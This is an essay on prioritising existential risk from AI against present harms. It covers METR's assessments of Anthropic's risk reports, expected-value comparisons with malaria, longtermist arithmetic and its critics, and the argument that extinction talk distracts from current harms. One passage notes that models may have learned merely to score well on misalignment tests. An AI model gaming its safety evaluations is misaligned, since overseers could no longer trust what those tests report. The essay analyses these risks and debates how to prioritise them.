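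Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment (goals at odds with what their makers intend) that the company had missed. Even so, the company had raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low", as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

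Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Sceptics can cite it as a low estimate from people who take the danger seriously, but the reassurance is only temporary because the models' abilities are growing.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how fast Anthropic's models are improving. METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the calculation. The models' scores on an index that combines many benchmarks had risen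 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Different ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4.

METR attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI's help with the research, while Tadepalli (2026) put the share below half in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Outsiders can't check the main estimate properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. As Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work.

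Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that superintelligence would arrive within a year under a naive extrapolation in which each speed-up feeds the next. That assumption is very uncertain, but even a much slower trend weakens the argument of Lazar and colleagues, who put present harms first partly because runaway AI seemed far off. A faster pace is not evidence of what the resulting systems would try to do. Better benchmark scores also don't mean that the automatic mines and factories Richards and colleagues thought a hostile AI would need exist.

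The acceleration has also tested their idea of checkpoints. Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for the automation of AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had now met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Planning to stop at a checkpoint works poorly if a company and its reviewers can't agree on whether it has been reached.

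### What is still speculative in December 2026

Loss of control over AI remains speculative in the strict sense. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) called the science of it "nascent" and considered even that description generous. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control, and training may simply have taught models to do well on the tests. Cotra thinks the danger is serious and finds it hard to set an upper limit on it with confidence, even for the next few months.

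The case for AI risk also still depends on many assumptions, but the evidence has strengthened some more than others. The incidents support the claim that companies will deploy systems that don't reliably do what their makers want. They give much less support to the claim that such a system would seek total power, and almost none to the claim that it would succeed. A critic can reasonably reject Cotra's extrapolation but now needs an argument that the danger is far off. People still disagree about whether the danger is improbable.

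Of the four meanings, improbability bears most directly on priority, though this leaves open how much weight to give a small probability of extinction. A long chain matters because it tends to make the outcome improbable, so a critic who has already lowered the probability for that reason can't count the chain again. Distance is a reason to wait if researchers will know more later and still have time to use it, but some safety work may take longer than the time left. Without a record, the true probability could be well above or below anyone's estimate, so the lack of one does not by itself lower a risk's priority, but it is a good reason to put some of the effort into finding out how probable the risk is.

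## How to weigh an uncertain catastrophe against a known harm

A safety researcher may think that AI is unlikely to kill everyone and still want to work on preventing it, while a friend who thinks the danger is real may prefer that she work on malaria. Both could be right about the probability. They may disagree about how many people are at stake, or about how much difference one more researcher can make.

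### Expected value and the break-even point

The *expected value* of an action is the average of its possible results, weighted by how probable each one is. A one-in-ten chance of winning £50 has an expected value of £5, even though each play wins either £50 or nothing. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that would kill 5,000 people has an expected toll of five deaths.

Suppose a disease kills 100,000 people a year. Over ten years it will kill a million, so work that cuts the toll by 1 per cent saves 10,000 lives. Suppose there is also a probability, *p*, that a catastrophe will kill all 8.2 billion people alive during those ten years. Work that cuts *p* by 1 per cent of its value saves 0.01 × *p* × 8.2 billion lives in expectation, or 82 million × *p*. The two kinds of work do equal good when 82 million × *p* = 10,000, which means *p* is about 0.012 per cent, or one in 8,200.

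If the catastrophe has a probability of 1 per cent, working on it saves 820,000 lives in expectation, 82 times as many as working on the disease. But the example assumes that the same effort cuts both harms by 1 per cent. Medical researchers have measured how well bednets prevent malaria, but nobody has measured how much a year of safety research lowers the risk from AI. If the effort lowers that risk by less than 1 per cent, the catastrophe has to be proportionally more likely for working on it to save as many lives as working on the disease.

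| Cut in the risk of catastrophe, for the effort that cuts the disease by 1% | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.012% |
| 0.1% | 0.12% |
| 0.01% | 1.2% |
| 0.001% | 12% |
| 0.0001% | None, since it would have to exceed 100% |

A critic can therefore think a catastrophe is fairly likely and still prefer to fight the disease, if she also thinks safety research achieves very little.

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments should do much more to prevent catastrophes, even if future generations don't matter at all. They consider nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. They estimate that the United States could lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points over a decade for less than $400 billion, saving 181,500 American lives in expectation. They value each life at $7 million,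 the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, and discount steeply because the benefit comes later. They still value the benefit at $646 billion, and about 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today.

The programme therefore passes the test that American officials apply to road safety, but a donor willing to save lives anywhere has cheaper options. Worldwide, the same cut in risk saves 5 million lives in expectation, at $80,000 each. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) puts the cost of saving a life with bednets at about $4,000. Even if the programme cut the risk by 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley think more realistic, it would cost $16,000 per life saved. AI safety accounts for at most $10 billion of the programme's $400 billion, so these averages are a poor guide to AI safety by itself. The better-use claim is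 about whether a programme is the best use of the money, and the averages do show that a programme can fall short of that and still be well worth its cost.

### Adding future generations

All these figures count only people now alive. *#18 David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, begins with the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and one that kills everyone. If only living people count, the second war is worse than the first by 82 million deaths, far fewer than the 8.1 billion deaths in the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war also prevents future generations from existing.

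*Longtermism* is the view that we should be particularly concerned with making the far future go well. Greaves and MacAskill defend a strong version, on which the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated in 2013 that if a billion people lived on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, there would be 10^16 future lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth a hundred million lives.

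Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1 in 100 such catastrophes. If only the 8.2 billion people alive today count, the money would save 82,000 lives at about $12,000 each, and bednets would save three times as many lives per dollar. But their most cautious estimate of the number of future people is 10^14, which assumes that humanity never leaves Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species. On that estimate, spending $100 on AI safety is as valuable as saving 100 lives, while spending it on bednets saves 0.025. Their main estimate is at least 10^24 people, which makes $100 spent on AI safety as valuable as saving a trillion lives.

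Counting future people reverses the result here, but so would a higher probability of catastrophe. If that probability is 1 per cent, the bottom of the range of expert opinion that Greaves and MacAskill cite, saving a living person through AI safety costs about $1,200.

Some people doubt that extinction wrongs or harms the people it prevents from existing, since they are never there to be worse off. Greaves and MacAskill reply that an AI takeover might leave a vast population in existence, perhaps of conscious machines, and safety work would then affect how well those lives went. This is a fair answer for some AI catastrophes but not for plain extinction. Greaves and MacAskill also concede that their argument fails if welfare counts even modestly less the later it comes. With a discount of 1 per cent a year, a population that stayed the same size for ever would count for only about as much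 as a hundred years of the present one.

Shulman and Thornley object on political grounds that a government that took the argument literally would cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for tiny reductions in risk, and would soon lose the support of most of its citizens. They recommend that longtermists ask governments only for what ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports.

### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

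80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* offers a rule of thumb for choosing a problem to work on, based on scale, neglectedness, solvability (which other writers call tractability) and how well the problem suits the person choosing. Scale is the good that solving the whole problem would do, and a problem is neglected if few people work on it or it receives little money. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* defines solvability as the share of the problem that doubling the resources would solve, which might be 10 to 100 per cent for an easy problem and 1 per cent for a hard one.

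Suppose that solving a health problem completely would save a million lives, that 10,000 people work on it, and that doubling their number would solve 10 per cent of it. The 10,000 newcomers would save 100,000 lives, or ten each. Suppose also that there is a 1 per cent risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 8.2 billion people, that 1,000 people work on it, and that doubling their number would cut the risk by a hundredth, to 0.99 per cent. Those 1,000 newcomers would save 820,000 lives in expectation, or 820 each.

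These numbers are invented, and changing one of them can reverse the ranking. Each newcomer saves about eight lives if the probability of catastrophe is 0.01 per cent, or if it stays at 1 per cent but 100,000 people already work on the problem.

80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* warns that people tend to pick problems everyone is already talking about, which are probably not the ones where they could do the most good. For years this was an argument for working on AI risk. After the publicity of autumn 2026, it may be an argument for working on something else, although a famous problem can still have few people working on it.

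### Diminishing returns

Neglectedness matters because the first people to work on a problem usually do the most useful tasks, leaving less useful ones for those who come later. Suppose 1,000 researchers split between two problems, with *x* on the more important one and *y* on the other, and the good they do is 3·ln(*x*) + ln(*y*). The natural logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly, so each extra researcher on a problem adds less than the one before.

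One more person adds about 3/*x* on the more important problem and 1/*y* on the other. In the best split these two amounts are equal, because otherwise somebody could do more good by moving. So *x* must be three times *y*, which means 750 people should work on the more important problem and 250 on the other.

If 900 researchers work on the more important problem and 100 on the less important one, one more researcher adds 3/900, or about 0.0033, on the first and 1/100, or 0.01, on the second. The next researcher therefore does three times as much good on the less important problem.

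Both sides can use this result. If the 900 work on present harms and the 100 on AI risk, a critic can believe that present harms matter three times as much and still agree that the next researcher should go into AI safety. If those numbers are reversed, someone who thinks AI risk matters three times as much should send the next researcher to present harms.

A critic may also give AI risk a much lower weight than 1. With 900 people working on present harms and 100 on AI risk, the split is exactly right if AI risk has a weight of one third, which is a ninth of the weight of present harms. If its weight is 0.05, the best number of AI safety researchers is about 16, so most of the 100 should leave.

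Greaves and MacAskill think returns normally diminish, since sensible funders pay for the best projects first. But a commenter on the forum post *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* doubted that AI safety necessarily had easy early gains, because the field had not settled on its basic ideas. If progress requires many people working together, the hundredth researcher may add more than the tenth. The logarithm is also a poor guide near zero, where it implies that leaving a problem alone is infinitely bad.

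### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

In the thought experiment known as *Pascal's mugging*, a stranger with no weapon asks a man for his wallet and promises to use magic tomorrow to save a quadrillion lives. The man is almost sure the stranger is lying. But however small a chance he gives the stranger of keeping the promise, the stranger can promise enough lives to make handing over the wallet the better bet. Philosophers call a theory of choice *fanatical* if it always ranks a tiny chance of a large enough benefit above a smaller, certain benefit.

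Greaves and MacAskill consider a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many people in expectation, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly let a thousand people die and save no one. They regard fanaticism, the willingness to take such gambles, as one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

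They also report an argument by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas that avoiding fanaticism has a serious drawback. If a benefit is certain, making it far greater while very slightly lowering its probability looks like an improvement. After enough such steps, though, the gamble is a minute chance of something enormous. Anyone who rejects the final gamble must reject at least one of the steps, and say that no increase in the benefit, however large, could make up for a tiny fall in its probability.

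A simpler reply is that the probabilities in the AI dispute aren't small enough for the objection to apply. At the break-even point in the first example, the chance that the work prevents a catastrophe is 1 per cent of 0.012 per cent, or a little over one in a million. Greaves and MacAskill point out that driving 500 miles carries about a one in a million risk of death, and people don't consider it fanatical to wear a seat belt.

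The chance is much smaller for one person. If spending $1 billion has a one in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, a year of work by a researcher who costs $200,000 has a one in 500 million chance. Greaves and MacAskill admit that the case is less clear for individuals. But people don't usually consider voting fanatical, even though a single vote rarely decides an election.

The objection is much stronger against calculations that count 10^24 future people than against those that count only people alive today. With 10^24 people at stake, the break-even probability in the first example falls to one in 10^18, and no evidence could show that a danger was less likely than that.

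### Multiplying guesses

Greaves and MacAskill say there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. Their figures for the probability of catastrophe and the effect of spending are both judgements, and multiplying them gives a result that looks more exact than either.

They reply that the guesses can be badly wrong without changing the conclusion. Assuming 10^14 future people, they calculate that bednets would rank higher if the probability of an AI catastrophe were only 0.001 per cent and $1 billion prevented only 0.001 per cent of such catastrophes. They consider that combination unreasonable but acknowledge that others disagree. The reply doesn't work for someone who counts only living people, because for them raising the probability from 0.1 to 1 per cent was enough to reverse the ranking.

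The effect of the work is harder to guess than the probability, because it may be negative. For example, safety research might make AI systems easier to sell and so speed up their development. Suppose a project has a 60 per cent chance of cutting the risk by 1 per cent and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected cut is 0.2 per cent, and the break-even probability rises fivefold, to about 0.06 per cent. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the expected benefit is zero however large the stakes are.

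Greaves and MacAskill think it is too pessimistic to assume safety research is as likely to backfire as to succeed. But they also draw a worrying comparison with people in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the distant future and might have tried to spread Christianity by force, because they couldn't have known how much science would matter. Greaves and MacAskill still conclude that people should act on their best assessment.

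Guessing at the effect of safety research is reasonable, because its critics have to guess too. Anyone who calls the research a waste of talent is also estimating its effect. Critics still have a good case for asking safety researchers to show which of their methods work, especially when the researchers ask for money that could buy bednets.

### Thorstad's criticisms of the arithmetic

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count fully, but still finds the usual estimates of the value of reducing existential risk far too high. He first objects that Bostrom's reduction of a millionth of a percentage point is a cut in the risk over a billion years. For humanity to have even that small a chance of surviving a billion years, the risk in each century would have to fall to about two in a million. Many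 longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent, and nobody alive today has much control over the risk in the distant future.

Thorstad also argues that the sums leave out background risk, the chance that something else destroys humanity later. In the interview with Pierson and Gibert, he compares humanity to a patient considering an unpleasant treatment that has a 50 per cent chance of working. At 34 he would accept it for the long life he might have afterwards, but at 95 he might prefer to enjoy the time he had left.

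If the risk of extinction is 20 per cent in every century, humanity can expect to survive four more centuries on average. With 10 billion lives in each century, the future holds 40 billion people in expectation, not 10^14. Cutting this century's risk by a hundredth, from 20 to 19.8 per cent, raises the chance of surviving the century by 0.002. Survival is worth five centuries of life in expectation, counting the present one, so the gain is 0.01 of a century, or 100 million lives. If the risk is 1 per cent per century, the same proportional cut raises the chance of survival by a twentieth as much, but survival is worth twenty times as much, so the gain is still 100 million lives. In this model, the value of a given proportional cut in this century's risk doesn't depend on how high the risk per century is.

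This correction matters a good deal for pandemics. One well-known study estimated that $250 billion of biosecurity spending would save years of life for $18 to $50 each. When Thorstad adds a background risk of 20 per cent per century and assumes the spending lowers the risk only this century, the cost per year of life rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

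He also objects that longtermists often estimate how many people a place could support and then assume that number will live there. Birth rates have fallen as countries have grown richer, and projections by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears suggest that only 20 to 30 billion more people may ever be born.

The next table shows how these assumptions change the break-even probability in the first example, if the same effort cuts both harms by 1 per cent.

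| People counted | Number at stake | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8.2 billion | 1 in 8,200 |
| Also future people, if birth rates stay low | 38 billion | 1 in 38,000 |
| Also future people, with a 20% risk of extinction per century | 48 billion | 1 in 48,000 |
| Also future people, with a 1% risk of extinction per century | 1 trillion | 1 in a million |
| Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate | 100 trillion | 1 in 100 million |
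| Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate | 10^24 | 1 in 10^18 |

Longtermists can reply that the risk may be high now and then fall permanently, perhaps once people have settled other planets or learned to control their technology. Thorstad calls this the "time of perils" hypothesis. He thinks it needs a very strong argument, because the risk would have to fall by a factor of 10,000 or 100,000 and stay there while technology kept getting more powerful.

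Longtermists can also reply that nobody should be certain of Thorstad's model. Even a 1 per cent chance of a safe future with 100 trillion people adds a trillion to the expected number. Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that he hears a reply like this at every talk he gives. He answers that the longtermists' case may hold under each of his corrections separately, but perhaps not under all of them together. Each concession also leaves their case dependent on a less likely future, which makes the charge of fanaticism harder to dismiss.

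Thorstad's corrections seriously weaken the claim that future generations make every other cause trivial, but they don't change the first row of the table. Someone who thinks that AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone alive, and that research can appreciably reduce that chance, doesn't need the distant future to justify the work. In a separate argument, Thorstad doubts that the probability is anywhere near that high.

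### The claims of people who are suffering now

Some critics would reject the comparison even if all the numbers were right. They think people suffering now have claims on the rest of us that a larger total harm elsewhere doesn't cancel.

Suppose the disease in the first example threatens 100 million of the world's poorest people, each of whom has a 1 per cent chance of dying from it over ten years. Cutting the toll by 1 per cent lowers each person's risk by one in 10,000. At the break-even point, work on the catastrophe saves the same number of lives in expectation but lowers everyone's risk by only about one in 820,000. A person threatened by the disease therefore gains 82 times as much from work on the disease as anyone gains from work on the catastrophe. Philosophers who compare claims one person at a time, without adding them up, would favour work on the disease.

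Greaves and MacAskill reply that this reasoning proves too much. A Briton who fought in the Second World War made almost no difference to the safety of any one person, and the same is true of someone who cuts their carbon emissions. Yet people sometimes have a duty to do such things. They also acknowledge a referee's objection that none of their examples involves passing up a chance to save many identified people.

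The known harm doesn't always involve identified people either, since nobody can say in advance which 10,000 people a cut in the death toll will save. The people threatened by the disease would also die in the catastrophe, so they have a claim to protection from both. Comparing claims one by one raises the break-even probability from 0.012 to 1 per cent, because at 1 per cent the work on the catastrophe lowers each person's risk by one in 10,000, just as work on the disease does. So even someone who refuses to add up claims may put the catastrophe first if it is likely enough.

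The objection is much stronger when somebody has caused the harm and owes a remedy. A man who stays in prison because a court's software wrongly labelled him dangerous has a claim against the court, and that claim is no weaker because a laboratory might prevent a disaster. If officials could always answer him by pointing to future generations, he would never get justice, since future people will nearly always outnumber the living.

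But such a debt is owed by those who did the wrong. The court must correct its mistake and an AI company must pay for the damage its products do, however much either spends on preventing extinction. A safety researcher who had no part in the wrong owes the prisoner no more than an astronomer does. The justice objection therefore gives governments and companies a strong reason to deal with present harms, but gives the researcher a weaker reason to change career.

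### "Big bang, low bar"

In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Price (2024) replies in *Big bang, low bar* that the editors forgot a basic rule of safety. The worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people. The night before the launch, engineers warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in the booster rockets fail. Managers at their company overruled them after NASA officials objected. NASA's management had aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of disaster, while engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the risk was about one in 100. Price argues that officials often have to decide using rough and disputed probabilities, because going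 ahead is also a decision.

Price thinks the standard should be much stricter for AI, because the possible loss is about 8 billion lives. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. He concludes that anyone who wants to set the danger aside needs an exceptionally good case, much stronger than the case needed to take it seriously.

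Multiplying the number of deaths a danger would cause by its probability gives its expected toll, which is a good reply to anyone who dismisses the risk of catastrophe merely because it is improbable. Suppose a danger deserves attention once its expected toll reaches 100 deaths. A dam above a town of 10,000 people then deserves attention if it has a 1 per cent chance of bursting and drowning everyone, and a threat to all 8.2 billion people deserves attention if it has a 1 in 82 million chance of killing them.

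A threshold that low admits more dangers than people can study. Price's answer is to rely on experts, whose estimates for AI he calls "very far from tiny". That separates AI from the stranger who wants a wallet. But if the experts are right and the probability is several per cent, AI would meet a much higher threshold, and the principle is hardly needed. If they are wrong, the principle doesn't help people choose which of many remote dangers to study first. The comparison with aviation also has a problem, because flights happen millions of times a year and Price doesn't say what in AI development would count as one flight.

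The principle also helps decide only whether a danger deserves attention, not how much priority it should get. It is a reason for *Nature* not to dismiss the danger, but a foundation can't use it to decide how to divide its money.

How strong the evidence must be also depends on what people are asked to do. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas on why hospitals and courts treat errors differently. An emergency room accepts many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one may kill the patient. A criminal court accepts that some guilty people will go free because convicting an innocent person is so serious. If the danger from AI turns out to be a false alarm, a few hundred research posts will have cost little. A long halt to AI development could do far more harm, including the loss of any medicines that AI would have helped to discover, some of which might have prevented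 a different catastrophe.

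## The argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics who make the *distraction argument* believe that talk of existential risk from AI takes attention and resources from present harms. If they are right, the loss from a false alarm about AI would be greater than a few hundred research posts, because the alarm would also have kept people from dealing with harms that AI is already causing. The argument is a form of the crowding-out claim, but it is mainly about what people say in public.

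Most people who make the argument do so in a few lines of an interview or an opinion piece. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) wrote it out premise by premise in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, which the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* published in March 2026. Their version runs as follows.

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype about AI and investment in it. It lets technology executives dominate the discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation. It lets AI companies frame public debate around future risks. And it leads politicians to propose laws about AI that may exist one day.
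2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

They ask three questions about each effect: whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. He is hardly a neutral judge of whether such letters do harm, though that doesn't make their replies wrong.

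Their version also makes the argument easier to defeat than it should be. The first premise asserts all four effects, so it is false if even one is missing, but a critic of extinction talk doesn't need all four. If fear of extinction did not increase investment but led a parliament to drop a bill on biased hiring software, it would still have distracted from a present harm.

### Investment and executives

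Investment in generative AI (systems that produce text or images) certainly rose. Swoboda and colleagues cite a figure of $25.2 billion, almost eight times the 2022 level. But they find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the rise, and suggest that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. This is plausible, since ChatGPT came out six months before the extinction statement of May 2023. Talk of extinction could still have had a smaller effect, because an investor already impressed by ChatGPT might put in more money on hearing that the technology could end the world, but nobody seems to have measured this. Lennard mentions that AI stocks fell during the alarm of September 2026, the opposite of what the critics would predict, though a few days of share prices are poor evidence about years of investment.

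Swoboda and colleagues add that more investment could pay for work on both present and future problems. They overlook that most of the money goes into more capable models and the data centres that run them, which critics now count among the present harms. If alarm did bring in money, it would add to the harm directly, which is worse than distracting from it.

They accept that company leaders are prominent but point out that academics, politicians and civil society groups also signed the extinction statement. But a list of signatories doesn't show whom governments consult. On 23 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI. Six days later executives from SpaceX, Meta, Google and other companies joined President Trump at the White House to sign a set of voluntary safety standards. *The Real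 Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) used the signing to introduce an interview with Gebru, an apt choice because executives at the centre of policy were agreeing to regulate themselves.

It is less clear whether governments consult AI companies because of talk of extinction. Swoboda and colleagues think the companies' existing wealth and power is a better explanation, as it was for tobacco and energy companies, and a government would surely consult firms of this size anyway. But the comparison is awkward for them because, as they note, tobacco and energy executives usually played risks down. Critics can fairly ask what an AI company gains when its executives warn of extinction instead.

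They also concede that lobbying for self-regulation could distract from present harms, but they argue that fear of extinction strengthens the case for regulating AI now. Both could be true of the White House standards, since companies sometimes use a voluntary agreement to delay a law and governments sometimes use one as the first draft of a law. It is too early to tell which will happen.

### Companies and legislators

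The paper is weakest on whether companies frame the debate around the future. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that they do, and give two examples from 2024. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. Whistleblowers complained to the American financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks, which suggests that the company wanted less discussion of every kind of harm.

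Neither example shows much. Pichai was responding to a scandal that was already in the news, so he hadn't chosen the subject. A company can also keep its employees quiet about its own failings while its chief executive speaks freely about the dangers of AI in general. In any case, the chief executives' warnings of September 2026 have made this part of the paper out of date, since at least some companies now do what the critics describe.

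A better reply is that companies would be taking a risk, because frightened voters and ministers are likely to ask for more regulation, which may also cover present harms.

In 2024, Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. Swoboda and colleagues conclude from these examples that politicians were not neglecting present harms.

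But the legislature had passed the bill before Newsom vetoed it, so lawmakers had spent a good deal of time on catastrophic risk. California has since adopted another law on the largest models, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and requires their developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Legislators therefore look ahead more than the paper suggests. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but not out of fear of extinction. Attention to catastrophic risk may still lead legislators to do less about present harms, but the California legislature passed the deepfake bills and the catastrophe bill in the same session, which is some evidence that it could address both.

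Swoboda and colleagues are more cautious about the second premise, that the four effects would amount to distraction. They argue that attention to one subject doesn't always come at another's expense, and they cite search data as a sign that interest in AI ethics has held up. But they allow that there may be some distraction. For example, someone worried about present systems may want to clean bias and abuse out of their training data, while someone worried about extinction may think this does nothing to reduce the danger. In effect, they conclude that critics haven't shown a large effect, which does not refute the premise.

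### Finite attention

Richards and colleagues think most researchers who warn of extinction are sincere but haven't considered the side effects of doing so in public. They base their argument on limited time and attention. Governments can pass only a certain number of laws each year, and academics can consider only so many risks. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so public discussion tends to gather around one subject. Extinction has an advantage over other subjects because it is so severe, however improbable it is.

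They add that preparing for one danger can interfere with dealing with another. Limits on the open release of AI models might help keep an AI from escaping human control, but they could also make models less transparent and help a few companies monopolise the market. A questionnaire asking scientists how their work might add to extinction risk could take time they would otherwise spend checking whether their results can be reproduced.

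This is a good account of how distraction could happen without a conspiracy, but it is weaker evidence that distraction does happen, because we can't tell from a limit on attention which subject will lose out when a new one arrives. A newspaper that prints more about extinction might print less about house prices rather than less about the present harms of AI. Richards and colleagues also concede that talk of rogue superintelligence can draw the public's attention to AI safety, which suggests that some of the attention given to extinction may not be taken from other subjects.

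They also write that giving priority to existential risk may weaken efforts against known harms, but that "the converse is not true". They presumably mean that measures against scams and autonomous weapons would also protect people from a superintelligence. But if controlling an advanced system requires research of its own, the converse is true, because a minister who thinks only about scams will neglect that research.

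Richards and colleagues may not have intended their comparison with asteroids to help the defenders of AI safety as much as it does. They observe that governments spend little on preventing an asteroid strike because it is improbable and other problems are more pressing. Yet some astronomers do track dangerous asteroids, and hardly anyone accuses them of distracting the public from climate change. A modest research programme that gets little press coverage seems to distract nobody. This fits Richards and colleagues' recommendation that research on extinction from AI should continue without becoming a global priority.

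### What companies gain

Gebru questions technology leaders' motives. Speaking to Democracy Now! in October 2026, she said they were marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as all-knowing and superintelligent, and lobbying to police themselves to avoid being held "liable through existing laws".

Companies could gain from talk of extinction in two ways. It could help sales, because a product that might outwit humanity sounds much more impressive than one that makes mistakes in a hospital. It could also help companies legally. Laws on discrimination, fraud and unsafe products already apply to many uses of AI, but politicians may be slower to enforce these laws if companies persuade them that AI is an unprecedented danger needing entirely new standards. The charge that companies gain legally is the more serious one, and it doesn't depend on attention being limited. To support it, critics would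 need cases in which a company escaped an existing liability by pointing to a new commitment on extreme risks. The White House standards aren't yet such a case, since a voluntary agreement doesn't by itself take away anyone's right to sue.

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) wrote *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* on behalf of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates how automated systems affect people. They argue that extinction is a convenient risk for a company to talk about. If AI stays under control, the company's profits are safe, and if AI escapes control, nobody will care about profits. By contrast, a company can lose money next year over a discriminatory product.

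But this leaves out what people might do to prevent the catastrophe. A ban on training larger models would cost AI companies a lot of money long before anyone found out whether the models were controllable. The three chief executives who spoke out in September asked for development to slow down. A critic can fairly answer that asking costs their companies nothing until somebody enforces a slowdown. Actions that cost a company money are much better evidence of sincerity than warnings.

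Lennard finds the timing of the September alarm suspicious, given the growing opposition to data centres and to AI in schools. But the alarm began with Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which would be an unlikely way to launch a marketing campaign. Executives may well have used an alarm they didn't start.

Even a proven motive wouldn't settle whether AI is dangerous. People who sell fire extinguishers have a motive to talk about fires, but the risk of fire is still real. The sensible response is to fund outside researchers who have nothing to sell, and some of them will have to study extinction risk.

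### AlgorithmWatch's position

Loi and colleagues write that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously, including those from increasingly powerful models. But they object to focusing solely on *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a hypothetical AI with cognitive abilities as broad as a person's.

They give two main reasons. The first is that people who treat AGI as inevitable ask only how to make it safe, not what kinds of AI a society wants and who should decide. Talk of the future would then distract people from a political choice as well as from present harms. This is a reasonable complaint about executives who announce that AGI is on its way, but it doesn't fit campaigners who want to stop AGI from being built, since they are asking people to make that choice.

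Loi and colleagues accept that work on present accountability and long-term safety could in theory inform each other. Their second reason is that this breaks down once people treat existential risk as categorically more important, because no violation of anyone's rights today can outweigh the interests of a practically infinite number of future people. They say this way of thinking "is designed to override the other".

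The critics are right about calculations that rest on the distant future. But people who count only those alive today can worry about extinction and still conclude that the next grant should fund work on present harms. Concern about extinction overrides everything else only when it relies on such calculations, and AlgorithmWatch objects mostly to the calculations.

Loi and colleagues also give some evidence of political influence. In 2022 a fellowship run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, placed a fellow in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy in 2023 and 2024. This link between funders of safety research and legislators is more specific than any that Swoboda and colleagues discuss. It shows access, but we don't know what Heinrich would have done without the fellow, or whether any bill on present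 harms suffered.

Some academics want a similar change of emphasis. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) review the assumptions behind existential AI risk and argue for moving attention from the worst possible outcomes to how AI is embedded in society, because any future AI will have to develop from there.

### Police brutality and faked evidence

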